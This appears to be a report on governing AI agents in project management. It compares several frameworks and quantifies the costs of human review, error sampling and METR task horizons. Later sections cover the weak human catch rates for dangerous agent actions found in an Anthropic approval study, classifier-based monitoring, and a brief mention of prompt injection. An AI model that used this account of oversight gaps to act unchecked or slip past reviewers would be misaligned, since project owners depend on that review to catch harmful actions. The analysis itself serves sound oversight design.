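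Sorting by tool can also put the same work in two classes. PeopleCert lists highlight reports under language models, which draft them, and under agents, which can compile a first draft from project data. The finished report might be identical, but PeopleCert requires the manager to check every figure in the first class and doesn't mention this check in the second, although the manager should do it in both.

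For agentic AI, PeopleCert suggests assigning agents to human roles. A benefits agent would support the project manager and the senior user, the users' representative on the board. A risk agent would support the project manager and project assurance. PeopleCert considers PRINCE2's separation of duties an ideal model for this, but sharing the risk agent weakens that separation. On the refurbishment, if both rely on an agent that overlooks the damaged pipework, they may both miss it. Whoever provides assurance should go back to the site records, or at least use a different tool.

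A list of tools also goes out of date quickly. The paper lists GPT-3.5 as the free ChatGPT model and GPT-4 as the paid one, but OpenAI had replaced both well before 2026.

### PRINCE2's AI practice guide: the type of work

PeopleCert's longer guide avoids this problem by sorting AI according to the work it performs. According to the *Introduction to PRINCE2 Project Management AI Practice Guide (Version 7)*, the six classes come from a model in ITIL, PeopleCert's guidance on managing IT services. They are creation, curation, clarification, cognition, communication and coordination. A language model and an agent could both do communication, so the class stays the same when the software changes.

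The guide uses the six classes to match AI to project activities, but apparently not to set the amount of review, since people remain responsible for validation, review and approval throughout. PeopleCert instead varies the amount of AI, which should be proportionate to the project's needs, risks and governance requirements. For the refurbishment, this could mean using AI to schedule the decorators but not the engineers who work on a ward's oxygen supply. Leaving AI out of a dangerous task is a simple safeguard, but it can be easy to overlook in schemes that begin with a tool already in use. Under the guide, the hospital would record such decisions in its digital and data management approach, the PRINCE2 document that covers how the project handles data and technology.

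### The AI Project Governance Framework: the organisation

The AI Project Governance Framework is a set of governance practices that an organisation adds to whichever project management method it already uses. Emanuela Giangregorio created and launched it in January 2025. APMG International's *What is Project Governance?* explains the framework's three principles. Human-centricity means that AI supports people, who make the decisions. Transparency means that a team can explain and audit the part AI played. Adaptability means that an organisation can scale the framework to its circumstances.

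The framework's main rule on review is that a human must stay in the loop, whatever the kind of AI. APMG International, which runs professional exams and accredits training companies, calls this "non-negotiable" and wants people to oversee AI actively rather than just monitor it. When an AI system recommends a schedule change, for example, the project manager and team consider the context, judge whether the recommendation is relevant and make the final decision.

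In *The what, why and how of AI governance in projects*, a Knowledge Train webinar, Giangregorio adds that people must still do some checking, however automated or independent the AI becomes. She worries that people will get less involved as agents build complete schedules and update records in real time, and concludes that they still need to check everything. The worry is reasonable, but checking everything would be hard in practice. A manager who checked all forty of an agent's overnight changes would be back to two hours of approvals. A rule to check everything also wouldn't help the manager decide what to check first.

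APMG International says the framework's governance can be scaled to a project's size, complexity and risk, and to how mature its use of AI is. In the webinar, Giangregorio explains that a complex project may need separate governance documents, while a simpler one may need only an extra heading in an existing document, such as one for an AI assistance plan.

The framework's levels grade organisations, though a reader could easily mistake them for levels of AI autonomy. A 16-question survey on strategy, tools, people and data places an organisation at one of five levels of maturity. At the lowest, "ad hoc", people each work in their own way. At the highest, "optimised", the organisation continually improves its governance. Even at the highest level, a hospital could still connect a badly tested agent to its contractors' email addresses.

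Organisations may well need this kind of assessment. In a poll during the webinar, 42% of participants expected an audit of their AI governance to produce some findings, and just under a third said they would be in trouble. The participants had chosen to attend an event that promoted a course on the subject, so the poll is weak evidence about project managers in general. APMG International, which sells the certification, also claims that organisations with strong governance have more successful projects, but it offers no data to support this.

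### Four working modes: complexity and risk

Assalaarachchi and colleagues imagine an "agentic project manager", a group of specialist agents under a coordinating agent, that works for the human project manager like an intern or a junior colleague. The human manager assigns each task to one of four modes based on its complexity and risk. Complexity covers the task's demands, such as creativity, expertise or social skills. Risk covers how uncertain the outcome of delegating the task is and what impact that outcome could have. As either rises, the human manager becomes more involved and the agents' autonomy falls.

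- **Guided AI-autonomy mode** is for simple, low-risk tasks such as taking meeting notes or sending reminders. The manager gives detailed instructions, and the agents do the work. She reviews the outcome, approves or rejects it, and gives feedback.
- **Supervised-AI mode** is for work such as drafting reports and emails. The agents consult her along the way and send nothing to stakeholders until she approves the final version.
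- **Human-AI collaborative mode** is for tasks that need the whole team, such as estimating effort. The AI contributes data and suggestions as one participant among several.
- **AI-assisted mode** is for complex or strategic tasks, such as project planning, negotiating and mentoring. The manager leads, and the AI provides analysis when she requests it.

The project manager can move a task between modes. For example, planning a large project belongs in the AI-assisted mode, but planning a small one with simple requirements could be collaborative. The manager can also stop the agents at any time. A central database records outcomes, feedback and decisions.

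The modes correspond to the four lower levels of Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. Assalaarachchi and colleagues left out the highest level, where the user only observes. Their main reasons are that project management depends on human skills such as empathy and leadership, and that AI meeting assistants have already raised concerns about accuracy and privacy. A person therefore reviews every outcome, even in the mode with the most autonomy.

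One of their examples shows how hard it can be to judge risk. They classify meeting notes as low-risk and describe success as the AI taking the notes and sharing them with all attendees after the meeting. But they also report that the transcription service Otter.ai sent details of a confidential discussion to the wrong people after a Zoom call, and business deals collapsed as a result. The manager's review can prevent this only if she approves the notes before they go out, which would put the task in the supervised mode.

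Assalaarachchi and colleagues also list incidents for two of the other modes. These include Deloitte's refund to the Australian government over a $440,000 report that contained errors and fabricated references, and court documents that cited invented cases. These incidents are good reasons to check AI drafts, but they don't show that four modes work better than three, or that managers would assign tasks to the right modes. They acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence yet, and plan to survey practitioners, build a prototype and try it with a software team.

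The scheme nevertheless has a clear advantage over PMI's three classes because it includes risk as a separate factor. A simple task can be risky, and a manager who considers only complexity will miss the risk.

### Conditional autonomy: whether to escalate

All of the schemes so far either fix the manager's involvement before the work begins or let her decide it. *Transforming project management* (Hughes, Hughes et al., 2026) proposes a model for using AI agents in projects that includes "conditional autonomy with escalation", in which an agent acts by itself while certain conditions hold and otherwise refers the matter to a person. The model's other three elements are mature data, transparency that allows an audit, and objectives that match the project's intended benefits.

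This is close to management by exception in PRINCE2, with an agent in place of the project manager. On the refurbishment, the hospital could let the agent move a contractor's date by up to two days if the work is more than a week away and doesn't affect an open ward. If 34 of the 40 changes on one night meet these conditions, the project manager has six left to decide. At three minutes each, that takes her 18 minutes instead of two hours.

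The saving depends on the conditions being right and on the agent recognising when they hold. If its list of open wards is wrong, the agent will make changes it should have referred to her, and she won't know. This is why data and auditability belong in the same model. However, Hughes and colleagues' article is conceptual. It offers four testable propositions linking the four elements to project performance, trust and value, but doesn't test them.

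### The refurbishment's tasks in each scheme

The table shows where four AI tasks from the refurbishment fit in each scheme. Where a scheme has no matching example, the placement is an inference from its definitions, and another reader might place the task differently.

| Scheme and what it sorts by | Draft the progress report | Warn that spending is near £3.15 million | Reschedule contractors and notify them | Draft the clause on late completion |
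|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, assistance, augmentation (task complexity and need for human intervention) | Automation: little intervention | Probably automation | Assistance for the schedule; sending the notices looks like automation | Assistance: an experienced person refines it |
| June 2026 AI standard (no classes of AI) | The hospital decides where human judgement is mandatory | Same | Same | Same |
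| Four kinds of tool (software) | Language model: check every fact and figure | Agent: find the cause, decide, keep a log | Agent, but the manager should decide on the action | Language model: check every figure and assumption |
| Six capabilities (type of work) | Creation; people validate and approve | Probably cognition; same review | Coordination and communication; same review | Creation; same review |
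| AI Project Governance Framework (the organisation's maturity) | A person checks it | The manager judges whether it is relevant | The manager makes the final call | A person checks it |
| Four working modes (complexity and risk) | Supervised: approval before sending | Probably guided autonomy: review of the outcome | Supervised for the notices; more human input for major replanning | Probably AI-assisted, because of the risk |
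| Conditional autonomy (whether set conditions hold) | Little relevance, since the AI only drafts | The warning is itself an escalation | The agent acts within the conditions and escalates the rest | Little relevance, since the AI only drafts |

### Why automation gets the least review in one scheme

The methods disagree most confusingly about how much oversight automation needs. Of PMI's three classes, automation needs the least human intervention. Most people would also call agents automation, but in PeopleCert's PRINCE2 paper they come with duties to investigate, decide and keep a log. In the working modes, an agent that writes to stakeholders needs approval before sending a message. A project manager who applied the PMBOK Guide's guidance on automation to her rescheduling agent would therefore supervise it far too lightly.

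Part of the problem is the word "automation", which PMI uses for a simple task that generative AI can mostly do. Most of PMI's examples produce a document, and somebody normally reads a document before acting on it, so even light review leaves one more chance to catch a mistake. When an agent emails a contractor, nobody at the hospital reads the email before it is sent. The extra safeguards in the other schemes partly replace this check, which PMI could assume in its examples.

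PMI's complexity-based classes help a project manager estimate how much of her own effort a task will take, but they are a poor basis for deciding which actions need her approval. When contractors have to be rescheduled, for example, working out a new sequence for forty jobs is difficult, and PMI's scheme rightly calls for an experienced person to refine it. Sending the notices is the easiest part, so by complexity alone it would need the least attention, even though contractors act on the notices and not on the draft schedule.

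PMI and PeopleCert would have the manager treat the progress report differently. When AI writes a report, PMI expects little human intervention, while PeopleCert wants the manager to validate every fact, figure and assumption. PMI's general rule that people must check AI information brings the two closer, but a quick read could satisfy that rule. PeopleCert's approach is safer here because a manager who only skims the report may not notice a missing order. For the minutes of a routine team meeting, PMI's lighter approach is probably enough, unless the discussion was confidential.

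The schemes also disagree about whether an agent may act without approval. Under the AI Project Governance Framework, the manager makes the final call on each schedule change. Conditional autonomy would let the agent make small changes itself. Neither approach comes with evidence from projects, so a board has to choose based on the consequences of a mistake. Conditional autonomy seems reasonable for changing a decorator's start date next month, but the manager should keep the final call on rescheduling engineers due the next morning.

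Almost all of the schemes would require someone to check the contract clause, which is an improvement on what happened at the hospital. But they usually assign the check to the project manager or to "an experienced project professional", who could improve the wording and still not notice that the compensation is far too low. The clause needs a reviewer who knows what a delay would cost the hospital, and the class of AI does not identify who that is.

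## Forms of human review and what they cost

All of these methods require someone to check the AI's work, which can mean anything from comparing a report with its sources before anyone else reads it to looking through a log a month later. Review on a project takes five main forms: checking every output, approving actions in advance, checking a sample, monitoring with the power to stop the AI, and auditing afterwards. Their costs differ because they vary in when a person looks and how much that person looks at.

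### What each form needs

Any review needs enough time, information that doesn't come only from the AI, and a reviewer who is competent to judge the work and has the power to refuse or correct it. Auditors face a similar problem when they use AI to examine a company's accounts. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, stresses that reviewers must be competent to spot likely faults and that some tools need a specialist.

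Checking every output means that a person compares everything the AI produces with the source material. For the hospital's progress report, the project manager would check the draft against the purchase orders. This can take almost as long as doing the work. In one of the FRC's hypothetical examples, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes. The tool helps the auditor focus on the relevant parts, but the auditor still has to read the minutes.

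Under approval before action, nothing takes effect until a named person agrees. The FRC and PMI both use the term "human-in-the-loop" more broadly than this. An approver who sees only "move the electricians to 14 May" can't judge the change. She also needs to know who else is working in the room that day and whether the electricians are free. And she must be able to say no. If her director has told her the schedule must not slip, and every refusal delays it, she will probably approve almost everything.

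Reviewers can estimate how often the AI makes mistakes by checking a sample of its outputs. The sample has to be random, because a manager who checks only the changes that look odd will miss the errors that look normal. Someone also needs the authority to restrict the agent if the error rate is too high.

In monitoring with power to stop, often called human-on-the-loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its actions. The warning has to arrive before the damage is done, and the stop control has to work. The World Economic Forum expects an organisation to be able to pause an agent, withdraw its access and restore the workflow without delay, and to have practised doing so. The rescheduling agent is not being monitored if it runs at three in the morning while the only person who can stop it is asleep.

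In an audit, reviewers examine the records after the work is over. They need a complete log of what the agent did, which data it used and who approved what. Audits suit project assurance, which is already independent of the project manager. An audit can lead to tighter limits or recover an overpayment, but it can't stop a notice that has already gone out.

### What remains possible as the agent speeds up

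Suppose the hospital's agent proposes forty schedule changes a day. The earlier estimate of three minutes per approval gives the project manager time to look at the new date. With six minutes, the manager could also open the contractor's order and check the plan for the room. Reviewing all forty changes would then take four hours, more than half of a seven-hour day.

The table shows what happens to each form of review as the pace increases. It uses invented inputs, with six minutes for every check and ten changes in every sample.

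| Form of review | 40 changes a day | 400 changes a day | 40 notices in 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every output | 4 hours | 40 hours, or about six full-time reviewers | 4 hours, but the notices have already gone |
| Approval before action | 4 hours | 40 hours, or the agent slows to what the reviewers can handle | 4 hours, if the agent waits |
| Checking a sample | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour, after the notices have gone |
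| Monitoring with power to stop | Practical if changes take effect slowly | Practical only with automatic alerts | Too late, unless software holds the notices back |
| Audit afterwards | Possible with a good log | Possible with a good log | Possible with a good log |

Approval is always technically possible, because someone can make the agent wait. But one reviewer can handle only seventy changes in a seven-hour day, however fast the agent is. If the hospital bought the agent for its speed, it will be tempted to shorten the reviews until reviewers approve changes without really checking them. To prevent this, the World Economic Forum suggests rotating the approvers and saving their attention for consequential events.

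Monitoring can fail when an agent acts faster than the person watching it can respond. A person who needs five minutes to notice a problem and decide what to do can't stop a burst of notices that lasts 80 seconds. Holding every notice in an outbox for half an hour would give her time to step in, with only a short delay. The World Economic Forum also wants time limits for escalation to match the speed at which the agent works.

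More steps make review harder even if the number of final outputs stays the same. The FRC distinguishes reviewing a tool's final output from overseeing it at control points during its work. A control point might come when an intermediate result is ready, when the tool is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. The FRC favors checking partway through because early errors can multiply and change form, and the auditor may then have to repeat the entire workflow.

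In another FRC example, a tool reads contracts and selects the riskier ones for an auditor to test. The firm relies on tests it ran before letting staff use the tool, rather than having someone review each classification. The tool refers doubtful cases to the auditor, who also considers whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company. This approach saves a lot of reading, but if the tool misclassifies a contract without flagging it as doubtful, that contract may never reach a person.

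### When approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show whether approving an action beforehand is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and L the loss that a wrong action would cause. Without approval, the expected loss is p × L. If the reviewer catches a proportion d of the errors, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but every review costs c in time and delay. Approval beforehand therefore pays when

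p × d × L > c

Suppose the project manager's time costs £40 an hour, so a six-minute review costs £4, and the delay costs another £1, making c £5. If 2% of the agent's actions are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors, L has to be more than £5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about £357, for the review to be worthwhile. These inputs are all invented, and the 70% in particular may be too high, since how well people catch AI errors has to be measured.

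If a wrong date for a decorator costs £50 to put right, approval saves an average of 70p, which is less than the £5 it costs. If a wrong notice wastes £1,000 of a crew's time, approval saves an average of £14 and is worth the £5. If five of the day's forty changes could each cause a £1,000 loss and the other thirty-five a £50 loss, requiring approval for all forty costs £200 and saves about £95. Requiring it for only the five costs £25 and saves £70.

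L has to be the loss that approval would prevent, which may be less than the total damage. If the manager would catch a wrong date the next morning, before anyone acted on it, approval the night before prevents very little loss. c should also include the loss from good changes that a reviewer wrongly blocks.

The value of d depends on the reviewer as well as on the AI. If the project manager is tired and catches only 20% of errors, but still spends six minutes on each review, the threshold rises from £357 to £1,250. Managers can estimate d by slipping a few cases with known answers into the review. The World Economic Forum recommends such exercises, though for keeping reviewers calibrated rather than for estimating d.

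When someone reviews the contract clause on late completion, their competence matters more than the time they spend. If the clause is bad, a ten-week delay would leave the hospital £180,000 short. With a one-in-four chance of such a delay, a bad clause has an expected cost of £45,000. With the same p and d, a review would be worth up to £630, which would justify paying a construction lawyer £400. If the project manager doesn't know what a closed ward costs the hospital, her d for this clause is close to zero, and her review is worth almost nothing however long she spends on it.

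The rule considers only average losses, so it treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing £5 million the same as a certain loss of £500, even though a hospital could reasonably pay far more than £500 to avoid that risk. It also requires a price for every harm, which is hard to set when a mistake could interrupt a ward's oxygen supply. In such cases the hospital should require approval without doing the calculation.

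### What a sample can show

The hospital can estimate p for this calculation by checking a sample. Suppose the project manager checks 300 randomly chosen changes and finds nothing wrong. The true error rate could still be above zero, since the sample may have missed some errors. But if the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

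After n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works for any reasonably large sample, but only if there are no errors. With one error in 300 checks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

At six minutes each, 300 checks take thirty hours. If the manager checks ten changes a day, she will need thirty working days. An error rate of 1% would still mean two wrong changes in every five-day week. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 checks that find no errors. Those would take 300 hours, which is probably more time than the exercise justifies.

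The rule also holds only if she recognises every error she sees. If she catches 70%, then 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 1.4%, not 1%. The checks must be independent too. If all 300 changes come from ten overnight runs, and errors tend to affect a whole run, she learns little more than she would from ten checks. A supplier's update to the model can make the old results irrelevant. The FRC lists updates that materially alter a tool's performance among the reasons for an audit firm to recertify it.

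Sampling is much better for measuring the agent's errors than for preventing them. With a 2% error rate, the manager's ten checks on any one day have only about an 18% chance of including a wrong change. But she can use the results to decide which approvals to drop. If she finds no errors in 300 checks and lowers her estimate of the error rate, p, from 2% to 1%, the threshold for approval doubles to about £714.

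### Long runs of steps

An agent that is nearly always right on a single step can still be unreliable over a long task. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps to replan the work after the ventilation units arrive late, and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty steps are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one plan in three will contain at least one mistake.

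On a real project, errors often aren't independent, because one misread delivery date can make several later dates wrong. The 67% still holds if the 98% is the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right, because the misread date then adds errors only to a plan that was already wrong.

If the 98% is an average over all steps, including those in plans that had already gone wrong, the share of plans with no errors could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 98% if all the errors are in a few plans where every step is wrong, perhaps because the agent occasionally loads an old list of wards. It falls to 60% if no plan contains more than one error, because with twenty steps and a 2% error rate, 40% of plans would then contain an error.

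Clustered errors spoil fewer plans, but they are easier to miss. If 2% of plans are completely wrong, a manager who checks fifty plans has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. She might then let the agent run unattended and find out about the old ward list when a dozen contractors arrive on the wrong day.

A check partway through helps somewhat. If errors are again independent, and a reviewer who looks at the plan after step ten has a 70% chance of noticing any mistake and then corrects it completely, the share of clean plans rises from 67% to 77%. The same check at the end would raise it to 90%, because it would cover all twenty steps. But if the agent emails contractors at step twelve, the reviewer has to look before then.

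### How long a task AI can complete

Researchers have measured, mostly in software, how AI reliability falls as tasks get longer. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR also reports an 80% horizon, for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing.

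A two-hour time horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner. People often mistake the time horizon for the time an agent can work alone, which METR (2026) lists among the misreadings of its results.

The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's March analysis (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The gap was similar for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model.

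The size of the gap depends on the curve that METR fits to the results. METR estimates the chance of success on a task of length t as

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a smaller β means a wider gap between the two horizons. For Opus 4.6, β works out to about 0.6.

A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten this curve and exaggerate the gap. When METR recalculated the results as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than fifteen minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two, reducing the gap from ten times to a little over four. The 50% figure is also very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

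Newer models do better, but their horizons are even harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It released an update with longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon and the tenfold gap still holds, the 80% horizon would be about four hours.

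The 50% horizon is the wrong figure for a task that nobody will check. A model that fails half the time can still be useful to a manager who reads the results and discards the failures, but if she doesn't check them, the failures end up in the schedule. Even 80% is low. An agent that runs one task at its 80% horizon every working day will fail about once a week and, assuming independence, will complete only about a third of weeks without a failure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

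Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would rarely help with a task it always fails. A project manager who gives her agent the same kind of job every week can find out which group the job belongs to, which would be more informative than the average.

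### From software tasks to project work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR timed knew little about the background, so they resembled a new hire more than an experienced project manager. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

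Rescheduling contractors is a different kind of work, because the plasterer may agree to a new date and then change his mind, or the hospital may decide halfway through to reopen another ward first. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about how well someone did them. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

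Some tasks in METR's November update required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test of AI has little in common with planning a refurbishment, but both involve choices that no program can mark as right or wrong.

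The tasks AI can complete in real work inside AI companies are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests. The companies' staff know their own systems and finish the same work faster than METR's testers would, but Naam argues that this explains only part of the gap.

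OpenAI's own results look better, but are still far from good enough for unattended work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, the two categories closest to a project manager's work. But these are OpenAI's estimates about its own products, and the company found that work that looked finished could still need substantial correction.

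The hospital cannot take p from any of these figures, because they describe whole tasks of a given length, and p is how often the hospital's own agent, working with its own contractors and records, sends a wrong notice. The thirty hours of checks would give a better estimate of p than any published benchmark.

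## How well people catch AI errors

The value of a review depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches. The earlier calculation assumed 70%, but real rates can be far lower. In a 2026 experiment with more than a thousand people, reviewers who had to approve an AI agent's actions stopped about one dangerous action in seven. Experts who spend days reviewing a finished piece of work can do much better, but few projects could do that for every output.

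Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can lead reviewers to make two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the project manager follows wrong advice, such as by sending the electricians a wrong date from the agent. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the AI didn't flag it, like the £100,000 order missing from the forecast. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, draws this distinction in its summary of earlier research on people. Omissions are probably harder to catch in project documents, because there is no wrong statement on the page for the reviewer to notice.

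### Research on earlier automation

In the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plant operators who no longer controlled the plant themselves but had to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. She argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

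Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use, and because an operator who hasn't been running the plant doesn't know its current state. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. If an agent fails after two months of rescheduling the hospital's contractors, the project manager will likewise have to find out who is due where before she can correct anything.

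Bainbridge's more serious irony is that an organisation automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the computer is right. The operator can judge only whether the decision looks acceptable. On the refurbishment, the manager can see that two contractors are booked into the same room on the same day, but she can't easily tell whether the agent's sequence of forty jobs is a good one. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own.

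Later experiments supported much of her concern. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed studies of people using automated systems and decision aids. Complacency, or monitoring a system too little, appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. It affected teams as well as individuals, so a board can't assume that a second approver will solve the problem.

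A reviewer can make the result worse than the AI's own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but slightly worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two did better alone.

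How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same setup was used with pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This would explain why a construction lawyer could improve the refurbishment's late-completion clause, while a manager who doesn't know the cost of a closed ward could not.

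These results measure final performance, which is related to error detection but distinct from it. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Only about 10% come from tasks such as writing, where people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments.

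*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the meta-analysis by arguing that people need to learn to adapt to an AI and that experiments should test this learning directly. A project manager who uses one agent for months has more chance to learn than someone in a single session, provided she finds out which of her approvals were wrong.

### Recent experiments on accepting AI output

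The effort needed to correct an error affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with help from AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. On the refurbishment, accepting a new date might take one click, while rejecting it means working out a new sequence. The manager then has a reason to accept the date even if it is wrong.

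Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of approval before action. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, and users traditionally had to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

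Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. If the hospital's reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, requiring approval would be worthwhile only for losses above about £1,840, compared with £357 at the assumed 70%.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, software that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Human approval would have added very little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. A board that puts a hurried approver behind an automatic check may overestimate how much protection the approver adds.

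The company used these results to justify replacing approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Even so, 13.6% is so low that human approval looks unreliable here unless the bias was very large.

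Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people who confirm every few steps get tired and stop providing much safety, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads.

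### What happens to review at work

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann et al., 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A survey like this can show that people know they should check, but not how many errors they find.

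*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used usage records to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without individual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of the agent's work that ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

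Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but interruptions don't measure the errors that users missed. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the reasons, and nearly all of the sessions involved software work.

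In a separate sample of actions by customers' own agents, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic explains this partly by the difficulty of approving every step of a long task. Some customers may also have reviewed the work later, where Anthropic couldn't see it. If the figures are roughly right, people were less involved in the work where mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

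Agents often need a person's help to succeed on long tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers OpenAI's researchers over six months, and an AI classifier judged the results. It counts only successes, so it doesn't measure how often someone should have intervened but didn't. Some interventions could also have happened because the person changed their mind, not because the agent needed correcting.

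The clearest evidence on workload comes from a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague would normally review. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

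Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company's response shows up clearly in how it reviewed them:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
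| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without a comment. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. As the workload grew, about four times as many pull requests went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention, because a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

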